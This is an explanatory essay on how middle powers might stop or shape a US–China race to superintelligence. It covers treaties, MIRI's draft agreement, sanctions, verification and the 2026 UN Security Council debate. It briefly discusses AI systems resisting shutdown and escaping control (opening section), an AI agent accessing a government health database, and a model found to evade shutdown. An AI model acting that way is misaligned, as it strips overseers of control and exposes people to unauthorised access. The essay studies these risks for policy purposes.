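The groups governments have formed so far deal mostly with access, testing and supply chains. Some researchers want middle powers to go much further and stop the United States and China from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. To do this, middle powers would have to influence research they neither fund nor host.

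### Why middle powers could lose whoever wins

One danger is that a superintelligent system escapes its developers' control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates a common argument for expecting this. Power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system might resist shutdown even if nobody intended it to. A system that escaped in California would threaten Canadians as much as Americans.

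The other danger is that a state builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. That state might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to impose its will on every other state. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot stop it alone. They can ally with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

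That bet succeeds only if the ally wins the race, keeps control of the system, avoids a devastating war with its rival, and afterwards respects its partners' sovereignty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances of these are 50%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then about 22%.

Researchers disagree about both dangers. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. To gain a decisive advantage, one developer would have to pull far ahead, which is less likely if several stay within months of each other. Governments do protect against less likely disasters, but protecting against these would be unusually expensive.

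### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

A 2025 sequel to that paper proposes a binding treaty that middle powers could begin by themselves. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to join without taking on the treaty's burdens or provoking anyone.

Once the treaty was in force, members would submit to verification that nobody was doing dangerous AI research. They would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If any country crossed an agreed red line, members would respond together so that it could not retaliate against just one of them. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could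 treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

The disadvantages of staying outside the coalition would grow as more countries joined. Eventually, either the US or China could badly weaken the other by joining first, leaving it to face the rest of the world alone.

The delayed start is sensible because it spares early signatories the burdens of membership if the coalition never forms. One of the two thresholds is harder to reach than the other, as these rough shares based on 2025 figures show.

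| Possible members | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea | 29% | 9% |
| The same group and India | 32% | 27% |

Rich democracies could easily pass the output threshold, but to pass the population threshold they would need either India or several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. India is already reluctant to join any bloc, and to join this one it would have to give up cheap foreign AI that it wants for farmers and schools.

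All members would make a version of that sacrifice. In June 2026 Europeans complained when Washington cut them off from two American models. If their own governments imposed strict import restrictions, they would lose nearly all American AI services, possibly for years. Open-weight models they had already downloaded would still work, so a country with a good fallback could join more easily.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some precedent for using trade to attract members, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they stood to lose sales, and the Senate approved the convention days before it took effect. But the United States had helped to write the convention and was already destroying its own chemical weapons. Trade pressure sped up a decision that the US government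 was already inclined to make, while the AI treaty would need such pressure to reverse a US decision.

An embargo on chipmaking supplies would also take time to work. Even if it stopped every new chip from reaching American developers, they would keep the ones they had. Training compute now grows four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms multiply that by another 2.8, so effective compute grows 11- to 14-fold a year. Without new chips, that growth might fall to about threefold.

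That estimate is rough because developers could devote more of their existing chips to training, or find fewer algorithmic improvements because they had less compute for experiments. Still, the embargo would probably slow American progress a lot without stopping it.

Washington could offer individual members incentives to leave. Canada, for example, could hardly join in the complete economic isolation of the United States, its main export market. Supporters of the treaty suggest heavy penalties for members that defect, but they concede that the treaty would hold only if leaders really believed superintelligence threatened their countries' existence. A leader who believed this might accept a severe recession, while one who had joined mainly for better trade terms would leave.

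The treaty's chances also depend on what the superpowers believe. If American leaders thought superintelligence was two years away and would settle the contest with China, they might accept enormous temporary losses to get it. The treaty is therefore most likely to work while superintelligence still seems distant, but middle powers have the least reason to sign it then.

Threatening force is the least credible way for a coalition to restrain the US and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will deter each other from racing to superintelligence. In Delaney's summary of the argument, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a state that feared for its survival would attack a rival's data centres with malware or even missiles. China might be able to make such a threat, but Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their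 defence. Few lawyers would accept that training an AI model in one country is an armed attack on another.

The last step, in which one superpower joins to weaken the other, has a different problem. China has far less compute than the United States, so it might welcome a treaty that halted the AI race. But once China joined, the United States would regard the coalition as a Chinese bloc, and Japan and South Korea would find it very hard to stay.

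### Deterrents of their own

A middle power that mainly fears domination might prefer weapons to a treaty. Powerful weapons are probably cheaper than a frontier AI industry, and a government that joins a strict coalition gives up some of the sovereignty it wants to protect. This objection is strongest if leaders do not expect superintelligence to escape control.

The research group Forethought recommends a similar strategy, in which middle powers would help the United States, bargain for access to its AI, and build factories, robots and chips that powerful AI would need. Those with nuclear weapons would maintain a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This would give them leverage to insist that an American superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush them.

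This makes more sense for France than for Canada. France, Britain and India have nuclear weapons, but Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. Breaking that promise might provoke the crisis they wanted to prevent. Some analysts also think very advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

Nuclear weapons deter leaders who do not want to lose their cities, but they offer no obvious protection against an AI system that no one controls. A government that took loss of control seriously would still need the superpowers to stop AI development, so the appeal of separate nuclear deterrents depends on whether a government fears hostile leaders or loss of control more.

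### A draft agreement led by the US and China

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes an agreement run by an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Other countries would join later, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, or pushed by sanctions. The middle-power treaty could borrow its verification rules from such an agreement, so the two plans differ mainly in which countries would act first.

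The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and Mistral's Large 4 probably used about twenty times the permitted compute. People could keep using existing models, but Europe and Canada would have to stop trying to train competitive new ones.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI and the European supercomputers would therefore need inspectors. The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms that might lead to superintelligence, and interviews and whistleblowers would help detect violations.

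Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Middle powers would therefore have bargaining power, because a pause by the United States and China alone would eventually become pointless.

Countries that held out for better terms would also risk having their data centres attacked. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement accepts that states may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail. The Council might admit states with particular leverage over AI development, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have good claims because of their place in the chip supply chain. Countries without such leverage, such as Kenya or Chile,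 would mostly have to follow rules written by others.

MIRI argues that a coalition could work despite holdouts if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. American companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud, so the argument supports a coalition that includes the United States much better than one that starts without it.

### Why a superpower might agree to stop

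Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Whether it could develop depends partly on how the superpowers see the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but race because each doubts the other will stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine whether pausing must go against a state's self-interest.

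Suppose, for example, that the United States values mutual restraint at 4, a race by both sides at 1, and stopping while China races at 0 (the numbers are invented). If it values racing while China stops at 5, it does better by racing whatever China does, so no amount of trust in China would give it a reason to stop.

Now suppose American leaders decide that even the winner might lose control of its system, which reduces the value of racing alone to 3. They should then stop if they think China is more than 50% likely to stop too. If outside pressure reduces the value of racing by another 0.5, whether or not China stops, that threshold falls to 25%. The same pressure would not have changed their decision when racing alone was worth 5.

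Real governments do not calculate like this, but the example suggests an order for the coalition's work. Good evidence about loss of control could change how much leaders value winning, and inspections could make them more confident that the other side has stopped. Trade pressure seems most useful later, once leaders have doubts about racing.

### The Security Council and the Call for Control

Official action has been much milder than either proposal. The best-supported initiative from middle powers is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* of 21 September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists leaders from 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The leaders of Norway and Finland head the list and made a joint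 appeal for international cooperation on AI on the day of the call, so they probably led the initiative.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to do it properly. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

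The last request is the most interesting because it would give governments an agreed moment to discuss stopping. But the Call does not define the thresholds or ask for a limit on development. Without an agreed response, the states might meet and express concern while training continued.

Of the five main candidates for an EU-led coalition, only Canada was on the original list. Eight EU members also signed, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The 20 countries account for about 15% of world output and 6% of world population. Even if they all signed the far more demanding middle-power treaty, they would fall short of both its thresholds.

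On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

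Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that no country could contain AI's risks alone. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026), and he wanted governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

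Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also supported international cooperation. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that the systems could be kept safe, and asked for common standards for measuring capabilities. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems to evaluate models and verify promises. Their support is useful, but both companies were still competing to build more capable models.

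The governments were further apart. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected the argument that rapid progress justifies a pause, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that countries would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated.

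China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That openness is welcome, but it demands little of China while the United States refuses oversight, and China has not committed to stopping anything. Both countries can veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council cannot force either of them to stop.

Canada kept trying in November, when Mark Carney, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He proposed methods for monitoring AI and ways for countries to learn from each other's incidents. He had met Xi Jinping the day before, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account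 of the meeting promised closer cooperation without naming a mechanism or timetable.

### What the US and China might settle between themselves

The superpowers have also begun to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included it.

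Talks between Washington and Beijing could reduce middle powers' exposure. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a quick explanation might prevent dangerous retaliation. But Australia would also want to know if an agent got into its health database, and a private channel between the US and China does not guarantee that anyone would tell Australia.

A wider bargain could even make middle powers more dependent. The US and China might decide, for example, that strong open-weight models were too dangerous to publish. That could reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it would also remove other countries' fallback if they lost access to American models.

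The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how other countries might influence an AI agreement between the US and China. In 1967 American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts, and countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes. They obtained stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and a vague commitment to disarmament. Middle powers could similarly accept limits on training in return for reports of serious incidents and guaranteed access to safe models. They would get better terms if they agreed on these requests before a draft appeared.

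### What outsiders could add

Middle powers could contribute most by working on verification, because they can prepare for it before the superpowers reach any agreement. Sweden did this for nuclear tests in 1976, when it persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientists, who spent two decades working out how to detect underground explosions with seismic stations around the world. Negotiators of the 1996 test-ban treaty could use that work. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it, but its stations detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests.

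AI development would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing because data centres don't produce seismic waves, and inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without seeing company secrets. Supply-chain records could help. Nvidia's B200 chip contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if South Korean manufacturers reported selling 8 million suitable stacks, inspectors would know to look for up to a million such chips. This would not reveal how the chips were being used, and China is building its own memory industry, but it would make a large stockpile harder to hide. Sharing sales records would also be much less provocative than an embargo.

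Testing institutes could provide the evidence leaders need before they consider stopping AI development. If British, Japanese and Canadian evaluators independently found that a model evaded shutdown, an American president would find it harder to dismiss the result as a foreign attempt to protect a national champion. The evaluators would still depend on the developers for access to the models.

A broad coalition could also make a limit look more legitimate than a private bargain between two superpowers. Canada led the negotiations that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines without the United States, China or Russia. The United States never joined but largely stopped using such mines. However, armies could give up landmines far more easily than the superpowers think they could give up frontier AI. The ban has also weakened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided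 to leave it because they feared Russia.

### The case for working on resilience instead

Schwab and colleagues treat Leicht's doubts about regulating American developers from a distance as a critique of the whole theory of how middle powers are supposed to influence AI. The critique is stronger against a halt than against safety testing, because a testing rule delays a product, while a halt would end a race that the US government wants to win.

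Sceptics can also point to China. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Shortly afterwards, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in working toward superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this to argue that others would continue if the United States stopped. On this view, a middle power should spend its limited money and goodwill on patching software, training workers and adopting good models, because these help regardless of what the superpowers do.

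But although resilience measures such as patching a hospital's software make it safer from today's criminals, nobody knows how to protect a hospital from an AI system far more capable than all its defenders. American policy could also change. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls do not show how much economic growth people would give up for this, but they suggest that a future president could slow AI development without defying public opinion.

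Much of the preparation is also useful for resilience. The same evaluators can warn a health ministry about a dangerous model and tell diplomats whether it has crossed a threshold, and they cost far less than a data centre. The sceptics' case against an embargo is much stronger. A coalition that withheld chipmaking machines to stop American research would use up the leverage it might need to regain access after the next cut-off, and it would probably provoke one immediately.
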